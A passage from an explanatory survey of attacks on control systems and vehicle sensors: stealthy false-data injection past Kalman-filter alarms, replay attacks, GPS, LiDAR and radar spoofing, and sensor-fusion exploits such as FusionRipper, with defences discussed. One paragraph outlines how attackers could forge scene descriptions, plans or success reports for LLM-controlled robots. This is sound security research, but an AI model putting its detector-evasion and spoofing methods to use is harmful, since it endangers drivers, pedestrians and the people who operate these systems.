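These examples use Kr = 0.05, as for the buoy. In a tank that loses a tenth of its excess heat each step, A is 0.9, so the error levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 degrees. For the buoy, A is 1, and the error grows by 0.05 metres a step without limit. In an unstable plant, such as a rod balanced on its end, deviations grow by themselves. If A is 1.1, the error exceeds 58 units after 50 steps and 6,800 after 100, although the average residual is no larger than before.

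*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives the exact condition under which an attacker can destabilize a system with a Kalman filter while getting past its failure detector. As *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) summarizes this line of work, the error can grow without limit only if the plant is unstable and the compromised sensors register the unstable motion. "Unstable" here must include borderline cases like the buoy (A = 1), where a deviation neither grows nor shrinks by itself. Mo and Sinopoli's page for their 2010 paper acknowledges that the published proof of one theorem was wrong, but maintains that the theorem is correct and links to a new sketch of the proof.

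An error can be dangerous even if its size is limited. An error of up to half a degree may be harmless in a water tank, but an error of up to ten metres could make a drone crash when flying between buildings. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* therefore calculates the whole range of states and estimation errors that an attacker can produce without raising the alarm.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

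A drift that one alarm misses might set off another. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) studied which attacks no monitor could detect. They define an attack as undetectable if the system could have produced exactly the same readings from some starting state without any attack.

Which attacks are undetectable depends on whether the monitor tracks the plant over time. A *static* monitor checks each moment separately, as the grid's residual test does. It can't detect any attack that acts on the plant itself and leaves the sensors alone, because the readings still agree with one another even though the plant is in the wrong state. A *dynamic* monitor also uses the plant's laws of motion, so an attacker has to keep the false readings consistent with those laws at every instant to avoid detection.

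Suppose a vehicle is standing still, with one sensor for position and one for speed. If an attacker suddenly adds 5 metres to the position, a static monitor does not detect the change, because a vehicle can be stationary anywhere. A dynamic monitor does detect it, because the position has jumped while the speed stayed at zero. To change the reported position undetected, the attacker must also falsify the speed, so that each change in position equals the reported speed times the elapsed time. An attacker who adds a constant 5 metres from the moment the monitor starts does not need to falsify the speed, because the data would look the same if the vehicle were parked 5 metres further on.

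For an attack to be undetectable, subtracting the readings of an attack-free run from those of the attacked run must give zero on every sensor at all times. Motions of a system that produce no reading at all are called its *zero dynamics*, and Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only these motions. They constructed such attacks in simulation, including one that destabilizes a small power system and one that takes water from a reservoir in a model of a water network.

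An attacker needs to falsify fewer sensors to hide which ones are false than to hide the attack entirely. The attacker can disguise which k sensors or actuators are under attack if and only if an undetectable attack on at most 2k of them exists. With the three position sensors, an undetectable attack must falsify all three, but falsifying two is enough to make the genuine one look false.

Like the papers on correcting false sensors, these theorems assume an exact linear model. They also start with systems that have no noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that any attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it, while noise allows additional attacks whose false signal looks like ordinary noise. But noise also makes some readings improbable rather than impossible, so an attack is no longer simply detectable or undetectable. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic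 Control Systems* (2017) therefore defines stealthiness for noisy systems without assuming that the defender uses any particular test.

### Replaying genuine readings

An attacker who does not know how the plant works can still use a replay attack, recording the sensors during normal operation and then playing the recording back to the controller while interfering with the plant. Sinopoli's abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this to intruders who play back old footage on a security camera.

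The recording has the right noise and the right relations between sensors because it was once genuine. The one possible mismatch is with the filter's current prediction, which may differ from its prediction when the attacker made the recording. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give the condition under which this mismatch fades. In a system with one state variable, measured directly, each step multiplies the mismatch by

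(A + BL)(1 − K)

where BL describes how strongly the controller counteracts an estimated deviation. Suppose A is 1, the controller removes half of any deviation per step (BL = −0.5) and K is 0.2. The factor is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the predictions differ by 1 metre when the replay starts, they differ by only 1 centimetre five steps later.

Once the mismatch disappears, the alarm goes off as often as it does in normal operation. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it flags 1% of the replayed readings, so an alarm is not evidence of an attack. In some systems, the factor that multiplies the mismatch has a magnitude greater than 1, so the mismatch grows and the detection rate approaches 100%.

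The theory assumes that the plant is in steady operation, which is common in a chemical plant but rare for a vehicle in traffic. Even in a plant, operators might change a target, such as the level of a tank. If they raise it, a recording of earlier data will still show the old level.

A defender can provoke such a mismatch deliberately by adding a small random signal to the controls and checking whether the readings respond. This can expose a replay attack, which replaces the live readings with a recording made before the signal existed, so the expected response is missing. Pasqualetti and colleagues show, however, that such signals do not expose every attack. In a linear system, the response to the test signal and the effect of the attack add together, so an attacker who adds a false signal to the live readings leaves the expected response in place, even without knowing the test signal.

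### What the attacker must know and reach

The results assume very different attackers:

| Attack | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Matching shift on a grid | The grid's current H | The meters that Hc changes |
| Corruption of q sensors | No limit | Any values on the same q sensors throughout |
| Slow drift | A rough idea of the noise and the alarm threshold | The position reading |
| Undetectable attack on a moving system | The full model and the true state at all times | Any chosen sensors and parts of the plant |
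| Replay | No model of the plant | All sensors, to read and overwrite, and a way to influence the plant |

*Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* similarly sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system, the data they can read and the data they can alter. It also demonstrates replay, zero-dynamics and constant-bias attacks on a laboratory rig of four connected water tanks controlled over a wireless network. Such attacks are therefore possible on real equipment, at least for researchers who know it well.

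Some of the most useful criticism of the power-grid attack comes from its discoverers. In 2009, Liu and colleagues accepted that H is usually secret but suggested that an attacker could piece it together from a commercial map of the North American grid, satellite photographs or information obtained by tricking staff. They warned of blackouts over large areas. In the 2011 version, they were more cautious, noting that the grid's configuration changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centres have the current one. They added that many meters are in protected substations and that experienced operators might notice something is wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate for large grids, which may limit the damage.

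The 2011 account is more convincing, because the proof requires the attacker to use the same H as the control centre at the time of the attack. A map shows which lines exist but not which are switched on that day. An attacker who works with a slightly wrong table, H + D, adds an extra Dc to the readings. The part of Dc that no real change of state could produce appears in the residual and grows in proportion to c. Imprecise knowledge may therefore be enough to hide a small error but not a large one.

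The undetectable attacks on moving systems require even more of the attacker, whom Pasqualetti and colleagues describe as omniscient and allow unlimited computing power. This assumption makes a defender's guarantee stronger, because a system that can correct q false sensors against an attacker who knows everything can also do so against one who knows less. But it makes the theorem weaker evidence of a practical threat. The theorem shows only that a successful attack exists, and a real attacker may be unable to find it or carry it out. Zhang and colleagues object that published attacks on cars assume too much knowledge of the victim, and their objection applies here too.

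However, attackers can defeat ordinary alarms without complete knowledge of the system. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) shows that a defender who only observes can fail against an attacker who has a model of the system and access to some of its inputs and outputs. Slow drift requires even less knowledge. An attacker who doesn't know the gain or the alarm threshold can choose a very small b, though the attack then takes longer.

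## How are false readings put into real sensors and data links, and how hard is it?

Control theorists usually assume an attacker can set a sensor reading to any number. Real sensors derive their readings from radio waves, laser light, vibration or images, so an attacker has to create a physical signal that the sensor converts into the desired number. The accuracy and range of these attacks vary greatly between sensors.

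### Satellite navigation

A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so fake signals with timing errors of that size can shift the computed position by tens of metres. Delaying all the signals equally changes only the receiver's clock, so an attacker who wants to move the position must shift the signals by different amounts that are all consistent with one false location.

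If a stronger imitation suddenly replaces the real signal, the receiver may lose its lock or report a jump in position. Zhang and colleagues describe a smoother method, the carry-off. The attacker first transmits signals that match the real ones, so the computed position does not change. The imitation then gradually overpowers the real signals until the receiver follows it, and the attacker begins to shift the timing. The error therefore starts at zero and can grow as slowly as the attacker likes, the kind of drift that a Kalman filter tolerates.

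The initial match is difficult because the false signals have to line up with the real ones at the victim's antenna. If the attacker misjudges the antenna's position by 30 metres, the timing can be wrong by up to 100 nanoseconds. The attacker must also track a moving target continuously. Experiments by Shepard and colleagues in 2012 and by Noh and colleagues in 2019 showed that satellite spoofing works on real drones, but both tested equipment that is now old. Receivers that compare several antennas or check the signal against motion sensors are harder to spoof.

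The metre-level control that Zhang and colleagues describe is accurate enough to steer a ship off its route. But a car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has only 0.85 metres of space on each side. An error of a few metres could push it out of the lane without letting the attacker choose exactly where it goes.

### Making a LiDAR register a nonexistent object

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is

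d = ct/2

where t is the time from firing to echo and c is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. One nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres. An attacker who sends a pulse into the receiver at the right moment can add a point at a chosen distance, but only in the direction that the LiDAR is measuring at that moment. Drawing the outline of a car therefore requires predicting when the LiDAR will fire each pulse.

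For years, researchers tested such attacks almost entirely on one model, the Velodyne VLP-16 of 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) compared nine LiDARs, three first-generation and six newer. Using better optics and electronics than earlier groups, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 from up to 10 metres away. Earlier groups had progressed from about 10 points to 200 in most injection attacks. A car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, so those groups had to arrange their few points to exploit a weakness in the detection software, whereas an attacker with 6,000 points can copy the shape of a car.

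Individual points in the copy were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. At ten scans a second, a shift of that size looks like a speed of 3.5 metres per second. A tracker would have to smooth out these shifts before the ghost had the steady velocity needed to mislead a prediction module.

The VLP-16 was also the only one of seven LiDARs tested for injection that accepted a shape chosen by the attacker. One older model fires two pulses at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. Five of the newer models vary their firing times randomly, and the sixth marks its pulses with a pattern, called a fingerprint, that the receiver checks for in the echo. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but they also prevent an attacker from placing each point precisely.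 The random timing alone scattered false points with a standard deviation of between 1.5 and 110 metres, depending on the model.

Sato and colleagues then used these measurements to simulate a fake car up to 14 metres ahead and ran the altered scans through trained object detectors. Five types of detector registered the fake car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but the averages fell to between 16% and 34% when random timing was used.

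Training data made an even larger difference. When the same type of detector was trained on five different datasets, average attack success rates under random timing ranged from 10% to 100%. The most vulnerable version could recognize a car from only ten points, which helps it detect distant cars but also means that a few scattered false points can be enough to cause a false detection. The 100% figure needs some caution because any detection that overlapped the intended location, even slightly, counted as a success, so the simulated attack could succeed without producing a convincing car in the right place.

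Zhang and colleagues' doubts about ghost objects within 5 metres therefore apply only where a modern sensor is paired with a robust detector. A modern sensor can also be paired with a detector that registers objects from very sparse data.

### Making a LiDAR miss a real object

Removing an object requires less precision because the attacker does not need to know when the LiDAR fires. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR's own, so nearly every measurement picks up a false pulse. Points on the real object then move to random distances, and those that fall outside the LiDAR's valid range disappear. This is partly jamming, because it hides the genuine echo, and partly spoofing, because the LiDAR reports false distances.

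In the comparison of nine LiDARs, flooding removed between 72% and 91% of points in the affected area on four of the seven models tested. It also caused a detector used in Apollo to miss five real cars for more than ten seconds. Two newer models resisted flooding, and the one with fingerprinting lost only about 2% of its points. The other uses an uncommon wavelength for which the researchers lacked a suitable laser, so its resistance may depend on what equipment an attacker can obtain.

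Aiming was a major obstacle outside the laboratory. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software hidden inside LiDARs, describes external spoofing as hard to sustain against moving targets because it requires precise aim and continuous contact with the sensor. Earlier experiments on moving vehicles reached speeds of at most 5 km/h.

A road test published in 2025 weakens this objection. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system that automatically aims at an approaching LiDAR from about 110 metres away, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They drove a car towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, four times at each of six speeds, with the attack system 10 metres from the pedestrian. The car's LiDAR was a newer model with random timing.

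At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, the detector had found the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop. If the software took half a second to react, the car would travel another 8 metres before braking, so it could not stop in time for a pedestrian first detected at 20 metres.

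Sato and colleagues also developed a version for LiDARs with fingerprints. It floods the receiver only while the LiDAR is scanning the target, so the attacker can send more pulses without overheating the laser. The extra pulses make it more likely that some will match the fingerprint by chance. In a stationary outdoor test, the attack hid a car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

The moving test of this version is less convincing at close range. At 60 km/h, the reported success rate was 100% beyond 40 metres but only 50% between 20 and 30 metres. At that closer range, the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time even without an attack. If "success" means that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack did no better there than no attack at all. It clearly worked at longer distances, where the unattacked detector was much more reliable.

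These high-speed tests measured detection and did not let driving software act on the result. In a separate removal test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed to detect a mock car and hit it. Sato and colleagues ran that test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road and with an older LiDAR. No single experiment combines a modern LiDAR, high speed and autonomous control.

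Research from 2026 finds that newer LiDARs resist the insertion of false objects better than the removal of real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses false points to mislead a vehicle about its own position, says that random timing or pulse signatures may limit its attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that none of the built-in protections is enough to prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. A more complex pulse fingerprint would help, but it would need more laser pulses. Sato and colleagues point out that doubling the pulses doubles the laser power over the same time, which could endanger people's eyes. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a chip that selects new random features for every shot.

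Attackers can also deceive a LiDAR without imitating its laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) did this with mirrors. A mirror redirects the beam, but the LiDAR calculates direction as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the echo in the wrong direction. Fingerprints and random timing cannot reject this echo, because it comes from the LiDAR's own pulse. The tests covered one family of spinning LiDARs, at low speed and in clear, dry weather.

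Electromagnetic interference attacks a LiDAR's electronics instead of its optics. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested it on five LiDARs and found that it could disturb points, remove them or switch a sensor off, although some models were more vulnerable than others. Injecting chosen points was harder, because the interference had to match the scanning sequence.

### Millimetre-wave radar

Many car radars transmit a radio tone that rises steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing tone has risen further, and the difference in frequency gives the distance. A transmitter that imitates the rising tone can make the radar detect an object that isn't there, change an object's apparent distance or overwhelm a real echo. Because these radars support automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection, such errors could affect ordinary cars as well as self-driving ones.

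The attacker must know or estimate the radar's waveform. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker observes several transmissions, works out their timing and how fast their frequency rises, and predicts the next ones. Prediction is harder when the radar varies the pattern randomly.

Distant objects are easier to hide than nearby ones because a real echo weakens faster with distance than the attacker's signal does. The echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so doubling the distance to a small object reduces the echo's strength by a factor of 16, while the attacker's signal travels only one way and weakens by a factor of 4 when its distance doubles. Nearby objects, which matter most for emergency braking, are harder to hide because the attacker has to overwhelm much stronger echoes.

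Changing an object's apparent direction is harder than changing its apparent distance. The radar determines direction from small differences in the signal across several antennas, so a simple fake signal appears to come from the attacker's transmitter. Zhang and colleagues say that directional attacks require precise control of the angle. To make an object appear to move, the attacker must also send a consistent sequence of false signals.

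An attacker can fool a radar without transmitting anything by placing specially patterned reflective tags in the scene. The tags alter the radar's own signal, which can make false objects appear or hide real ones. But a tag has to be in the right place, and many cars check radar against other sensors, so a false radar object may not cause braking.

### Motion sensors

Sound can make a motion sensor report false movement by shaking the tiny parts inside it. These parts respond most strongly at one pitch, their resonant frequency, just as a swing moves furthest when pushed in time.

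A fast vibration can produce a steady false value instead of averaging out, because the electronics take readings only at intervals. If the sensor's moving part completes a whole number of vibrations between readings, every reading catches it at the same point in its movement. A slight mismatch makes the false value oscillate slowly, which is why disturbing a sensor is easier than making it report a chosen motion.

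Disturbing a drone's motion sensors may be enough to crash it, because it uses them to stay upright and an error reaches the motors almost immediately. A ground vehicle doesn't have to stay airborne, and it has more time to correct a false motion reading using its other sensors.

The attacker needs a nearby, well-aimed sound source, and even that may not be enough. Some flight controllers contain several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a tone that strongly affects one may have little effect on another, and software can compare their readings.

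Electromagnetic interference induces false signals in the sensor's wiring, power supply or circuitry without having to move the mechanical part, so acoustic insulation offers no protection. Researchers have also used powerful laser pulses to make gyroscopes vibrate, but Zhang and colleagues describe this as possible only in the laboratory so far.

### Cameras

Cameras are easy to influence because they record whatever light reaches them, but making the image cause a particular error is harder. A bright light can hide part of a scene, and infrared light may be visible to the camera but not to people nearby. Patterns projected onto roads or vehicles can make detection software miss an object or register a false one. One method projects the pattern in short bursts to evade software that looks for anomalies.

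Many low-flying drones estimate their movement by tracking the ground's texture with a downward-facing camera. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that project light or laser patterns onto the ground, creating features that stay still relative to the camera. The drone therefore measures no movement and drifts. The attack works best at low altitude or indoors, where the projected pattern can dominate the image.

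Printed patches, a kind of adversarial perturbation, need no equipment during the attack. But a patch is fixed, and its apparent size, angle and lighting change constantly as a vehicle approaches. Attackers can make a patch more reliable by optimizing it over many simulated views, but this does not remove the problem. Attacks using lasers or projected light also work less well on nearby objects.

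Sound can affect cameras too. A camera's stabilizer uses motion sensors to counteract shaking, so false motion readings make it shift an image that should stay steady. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, a patch alone changed neither the car's detector nor its output, but it caused an error once sound blurred the image. An attacker could therefore leave the patch in place and use sound as a trigger, though the patch must be in view and the sound source close to the camera.

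### Links, middleware and public broadcasts

An attacker who forges messages does not have to physically manipulate the sensor. On a ROS 2 network without authentication, the attacker can publish to the LiDAR's topic, the named channel that carries its scans, and set all 360 distances exactly. But the real LiDAR may keep publishing, so the robot can receive true and false scans in turn unless the attacker blocks the true ones.

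A robot that relies on a remote language model gives attackers more links to target. Nagaraja and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter the scene description sent to the model, or replace the safe plan it sends back with a different one. An attacker could also redirect the connection to a fake model service or substitute the video from an external camera. Encryption with properly checked certificates would stop simple interception, so the attacker would need to compromise the certificates or one of the connected machines. Running the model on the robot removes the remote link but leaves the sensors and the robot's internal network exposed.

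The return path matters because these robots often use the result of one action to choose the next. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback loop as a way for the model to detect failures and correct its plan. A forged report of success prevents that correction. An attacker might also replay an old command that was safe before the robot moved. Nagaraja and colleagues' analysis identifies these possibilities from a system diagram and published attacks. It includes no experiments of its own, so it cannot show how often these attacks would succeed.

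Ships also broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and aircraft do so through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Both systems have public message formats, and neither authenticates the sender in its standard form. Someone with a suitable transmitter can therefore send receivers within range a report of a fake ship or aircraft with any position and speed. A collision-avoidance system that trusts the report could change course to avoid something that isn't there. Radar can expose the fake because a nonexistent ship or aircraft produces no echo.

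A genuine ship or aircraft can also broadcast a false position, because AIS and ADS-B normally take their positions from a satellite navigation receiver, which can be spoofed. Authenticating the broadcast would not correct this error, because it would prove only who sent the message.

### What each channel demands

| Channel | Proximity | Knowledge and skill | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Radio range | Imitate several signals and track the victim | Metres |
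| LiDAR, false object | Clear line of sight | Predict each laser pulse | About 10 cm within a scan on one older model; poor on newer ones |
| LiDAR, removal | Clear line of sight; about 110 m in a road test | Aim continuously; know the scan timing for some newer models | Accurate aim, but no control of individual points |
| Radar | Close enough to compete with real echoes | Know or estimate the waveform | High for direction and movement |
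| Motion sensors | Usually very close | Find the sensor's resonance or electrical weakness | Low for disturbance, high for a chosen motion |
| Cameras | In view, or close for sound | Anticipate lighting, viewpoint and software | Varies with the pattern and scene |
| Middleware and private links | Network access or radio range | Gain access and know the message format | Exact values |
| AIS and ADS-B | Radio range | Produce valid public messages | Exact values |

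Getting into a network can be harder than getting a position beside a road, but it gives an attacker much better control. A forged message can contain the exact values needed to keep several readings consistent. Using light, sound or radio signals to fool a sensor adds errors, which make it much harder to carry out the precisely coordinated attacks that control theory shows to be undetectable.

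## Why does combining several sensors not solve the problem?

Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, stops many attacks, but an attacker who understands how the software combines them can sometimes succeed by falsifying only one. Fusion helps because the software can check one sensor against another. If a car's LiDAR reports an obstacle that its camera does not show, the software can discard the obstacle. To get past that check, the attacker must make both sensors report the same false obstacle at the same moment.

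### What fusion stops

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added false LiDAR points imitating a car to recorded street scenes, regardless of what the camera showed. Three of the four camera-LiDAR detectors in this test generally registered the fake car in fewer than 5% of cases. The fourth was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

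Fusion can also protect a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested the localization software in Apollo, which Baidu uses in self-driving taxis. The software combines a satellite receiver, motion sensors and a LiDAR locator, a program that matches each laser scan to a stored map. Its reported position error is about 5 centimetres.

Shen and colleagues took a four-minute recording from a real car and searched each ten-second stretch for the false satellite positions that would move the estimate furthest. In 76% of the stretches, the estimate moved less than 0.9 metres, roughly the distance at which a car leaves an ordinary local road. With noise-free synthetic data, it never moved more than 8 centimetres. The software rejects satellite positions that differ too much from its estimate, so the first false reading could shift the estimate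 by only about 6 centimetres. The LiDAR locator reports five times between satellite readings and pulled the estimate back each time. (The search optimized one reading at a time, so a cleverer sequence might do somewhat better.)

Researchers often recommend fusion without this kind of test. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception. Sixteen of them proposed a defence that uses several sensors, often with no evidence that it would stop the attack in question.

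### How a false source takes over

Shen and colleagues found that the position estimate moved more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially, in 14% of the stretches they searched. They call this the take-over effect, which arises from how a Kalman filter weights its sources.

The filter gives a satellite reading the weight

P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the filter's current estimate and R is the variance of the reading. Apollo's filter also applies an outlier test, which typically rejects a reading if it differs from the estimate by more than 1.96 × √(P + R). Suppose the satellite reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The filter's own uncertainty then makes a large difference:

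| | Filter confident | Filter uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.05 m | 0.30 m |
| Weight of the satellite reading | 20% | 90% |
| Largest difference that passes the test | 0.22 m | 0.62 m |
| Largest shift from one false reading | 0.04 m | 0.56 m |

Uncertainty in the filter's estimate helps the attacker because the filter then accepts readings with larger errors and gives them more weight. A single false reading can move the uncertain estimate about 13 times as far as the more certain one.

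The false reading also makes the filter more confident. In the uncertain case, the standard deviation of its estimate falls from 0.30 to about 0.09 metres. Suppose the LiDAR locator then recovers and reports the true position with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. Its report is 0.56 metres from the estimate, but the test now allows a difference of only 0.21 metres, so the filter rejects the true position as an outlier. (A real filter regains some uncertainty as the car moves, which this example leaves out.)

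Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in Apollo's logs, where the filter began to reject the LiDAR positions late in the affected stretches. Take-over was most closely associated with high uncertainty in the filter's estimate and in the LiDAR locator. The correlations were moderate (0.42 and 0.44), so these factors only partly predict when it happens. Rain, fog or an outdated map can make LiDAR matching worse, and satellite positioning becomes less accurate when signals bounce off buildings.

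### FusionRipper

An attacker outside the car cannot see how confident the filter is. In FusionRipper, an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker infers this from how the car moves. The attacker follows the car and adds a small, constant error to its satellite position. The filter usually corrects for this, and the car stays in its lane. If the car drifts as far as the lane line, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker starts to increase the error exponentially.

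The researchers tested the attack on six recordings of real sensor data, one from Apollo and five from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. Three of the KAIST recordings were on local roads and two were on highways. They lacked the map that the LiDAR locator needs, so the researchers assumed a locator that always reported the true position. They also chose the local recordings on which the filter was most confident. Both choices should make the attack harder, and its success on the KAIST recordings suggests that take-over does not require errors in the LiDAR positions.

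An attack counted as successful if, within two minutes, it shifted the car's estimated position far enough sideways to put the car off the road or in the oncoming lane. On local roads, it takes a shift of about 0.9 metres to leave the road and about 2.4 metres to enter the oncoming lane.

| Test | Off the road | Oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, lowest of six | 97% | 91% |
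| Settings chosen beforehand, average of five | 84% | 81% |
| Constant error only, Apollo recording | 14% | 7% |
| Growing error only, Apollo recording | 10% | 5% |
| Random errors, Apollo recording | 4% | 0.2% |

The paper's abstract gives the lowest oncoming-lane rate as 91.3%, while its detailed results list 91.1%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. The top row is the best known result but also the most favorable to the attacker, because Shen and colleagues tried many settings on each recording and reported the best. The second row is closer to what an attacker could achieve, since it uses settings found on other recordings from the same vehicle. Finding those settings took about 42 simulated trips of 90 seconds each. The low rates for a constant or growing error alone show how much the attack depends on waiting for the right moment.

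Shen and colleagues tested the attack through calculation and simulation, without a real car. When they calculated how Apollo's steering would respond on Apollo's own recording, the attack's success rates stayed at 97% and 94%. In a driving simulator with the full Apollo software, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Apollo's perception module did not prevent this because it detects obstacles, and Apollo relies on localization to detect that the car is leaving the road.

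The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker can control the false position precisely. Shen and colleagues assumed a total error of about 6 centimetres, based on the satellite receiver's ordinary accuracy and an attacker who follows in a car with equipment as good as the victim's. When they raised the error to about 17 centimetres, the success rates on the Apollo recording fell to 84% and 74%. Zhang and colleagues consider errors on the order of a metre more typical of satellite spoofing outside the laboratory, far larger than those Shen and colleagues tested. FusionRipper is therefore strong evidence that fusion has this weakness, but much weaker evidence that someone could exploit it on the road.

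It is also unclear how many systems share the weakness. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other Kalman filters, but those filters were already less accurate than Apollo's, with errors of 1 to 2 metres, and random errors also pushed the car off the road in more than 95% of trials with them. Shen and colleagues could not test the software of companies such as Waymo because it is not public.

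### When only one sensor measures the distance

A single camera shows the direction of a car but does not measure its distance. If a system relies on LiDAR for distance, it has only one source for that measurement, however many sensors it has. An attacker can falsify the LiDAR's distance reading without contradicting the camera.

Extending a car's outline in a camera image out into the scene forms a narrow pyramid, called a frustum, that contains every place the car could be. In what Hallyburton and colleagues call the frustum attack, the attacker adds false LiDAR points inside this pyramid, in front of or behind the real car. The camera still shows a car in that direction, which is consistent with both the false and the real points. In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 genuine points. After the researchers added 20 false points about 7 metres behind it, the detector placed the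 car at the false points.

Researchers simulated more than 75 million attacks that add false points to LiDAR data. They tested seven detectors, three that used only LiDAR and four that combined it with a camera. Nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away was vulnerable to at least one combination of number and placement of false points. An attacker would still have to pick a combination that works, so this is not an attack success rate. But the attacker needs no knowledge of the detection software, and fewer than 20 points were usually enough.

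The attack can also make a vehicle appear to move. In a simulated highway scene, Hallyburton and colleagues placed five sets of false points over one second, each further beyond the car ahead. The car appeared to accelerate away despite the tracker's outlier test. A victim vehicle using adaptive cruise control would then speed up towards the car, even though the real distance between them had stayed constant.

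The eighth system was Apollo. The researchers recorded sensor data in a simulator, added false points and ran Apollo on the result. It detected a nonexistent object close ahead and braked hard. They replayed its commands in the simulator only afterward, so the braking did not affect the sensor data Apollo received.

The physical demonstration used a stationary laser and a stationary victim with a VLP-16 LiDAR, an older model that is unusually easy to spoof. In the frustum simulations with random points, the points' depth had a standard deviation of only 10 centimetres. Random pulse timing on newer LiDARs scatters false points by at least 1.5 metres. This could break up the cluster, though some detectors register a car from very few points.

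### Fooling two sensors at once

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the assumption that an attacker cannot attack all the sensors at once. They designed an object that both camera and LiDAR detection would miss, 3D-printed it, and recorded it with real sensors. A car that fails to detect such an object might drive into it. This attack is an adversarial perturbation, not spoofing. Fusion does not help because the same shape exploits weaknesses in how the software interprets both sensors' readings.

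Hallyburton and colleagues point out that designing such an object requires access to the victim's perception models or close substitutes. Cao and colleagues found that their attack transferred between fusion algorithms, which makes this requirement less strict.

An attacker can also target each sensor with a separate signal. Khan and colleagues simulated aiming an infrared laser at the camera while adding false points to the LiDAR data, and the combined system detected a nonexistent object with high confidence. The simulation was entirely digital, so it does not show whether someone could aim both signals at a moving car and time them correctly.

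### Sensors that share an input

Sensors can look independent and still depend on the same data, like the two positions that the autopilot of the *Royal Majesty* compared.

A car's LiDAR can depend on satellite navigation. If each scan takes a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres during the scan, so the software has to correct each point for the car's movement. Some systems use satellite positions to do this. If false positions imply a speed of 30 metres per second, the software corrects for 3 metres of movement instead of 2, and points from the start and end of the scan are misaligned by a metre.

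Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Li and colleagues that uses this dependence. Subtle errors in the satellite position distort the LiDAR points until the detection software makes mistakes. The attacker never aims a laser at the car, so random pulse timing and fingerprints offer no protection. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the attack is feasible because its design relies on the victim's own LiDAR image. Even so, LiDAR and satellite navigation are not independent sources in any system that uses satellite position to correct its LiDAR scans.

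Fusion also depends on the sensor readings coming from the same moment. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in a recorded scene, a detector called BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Attackers can cause delays by giving the detection software many false objects to process, and earlier studies produced delays of more than 8 seconds in some cases. BEVFusion is unusually sensitive to late LiDAR data, so other detectors may do better. A vehicle could also check the age of each reading and discard late data, but it would then have to drive without that sensor.

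### Defences for combined sensors

Shen and colleagues suggest checking a car's estimated position against the lane markings in its camera image. FusionRipper moves the car out of its lane, which a camera should be able to detect. Many cars already have lane detection, but when the study appeared in 2020, Apollo used it only to calibrate the camera, and Autoware did not use it at all.

Shen and colleagues did not test this defence, and they expect difficulties. The check must not raise an alarm when the car changes lanes deliberately or when the markings are worn, and attackers can fool lane detection too. Even with a perfect alarm, the car would have no trustworthy position and might have to stop in the middle of a highway. Using the camera to correct the position would avoid the stop, but the software would again have to decide how much weight to give each source, and an attacker could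 try to exploit that decision.

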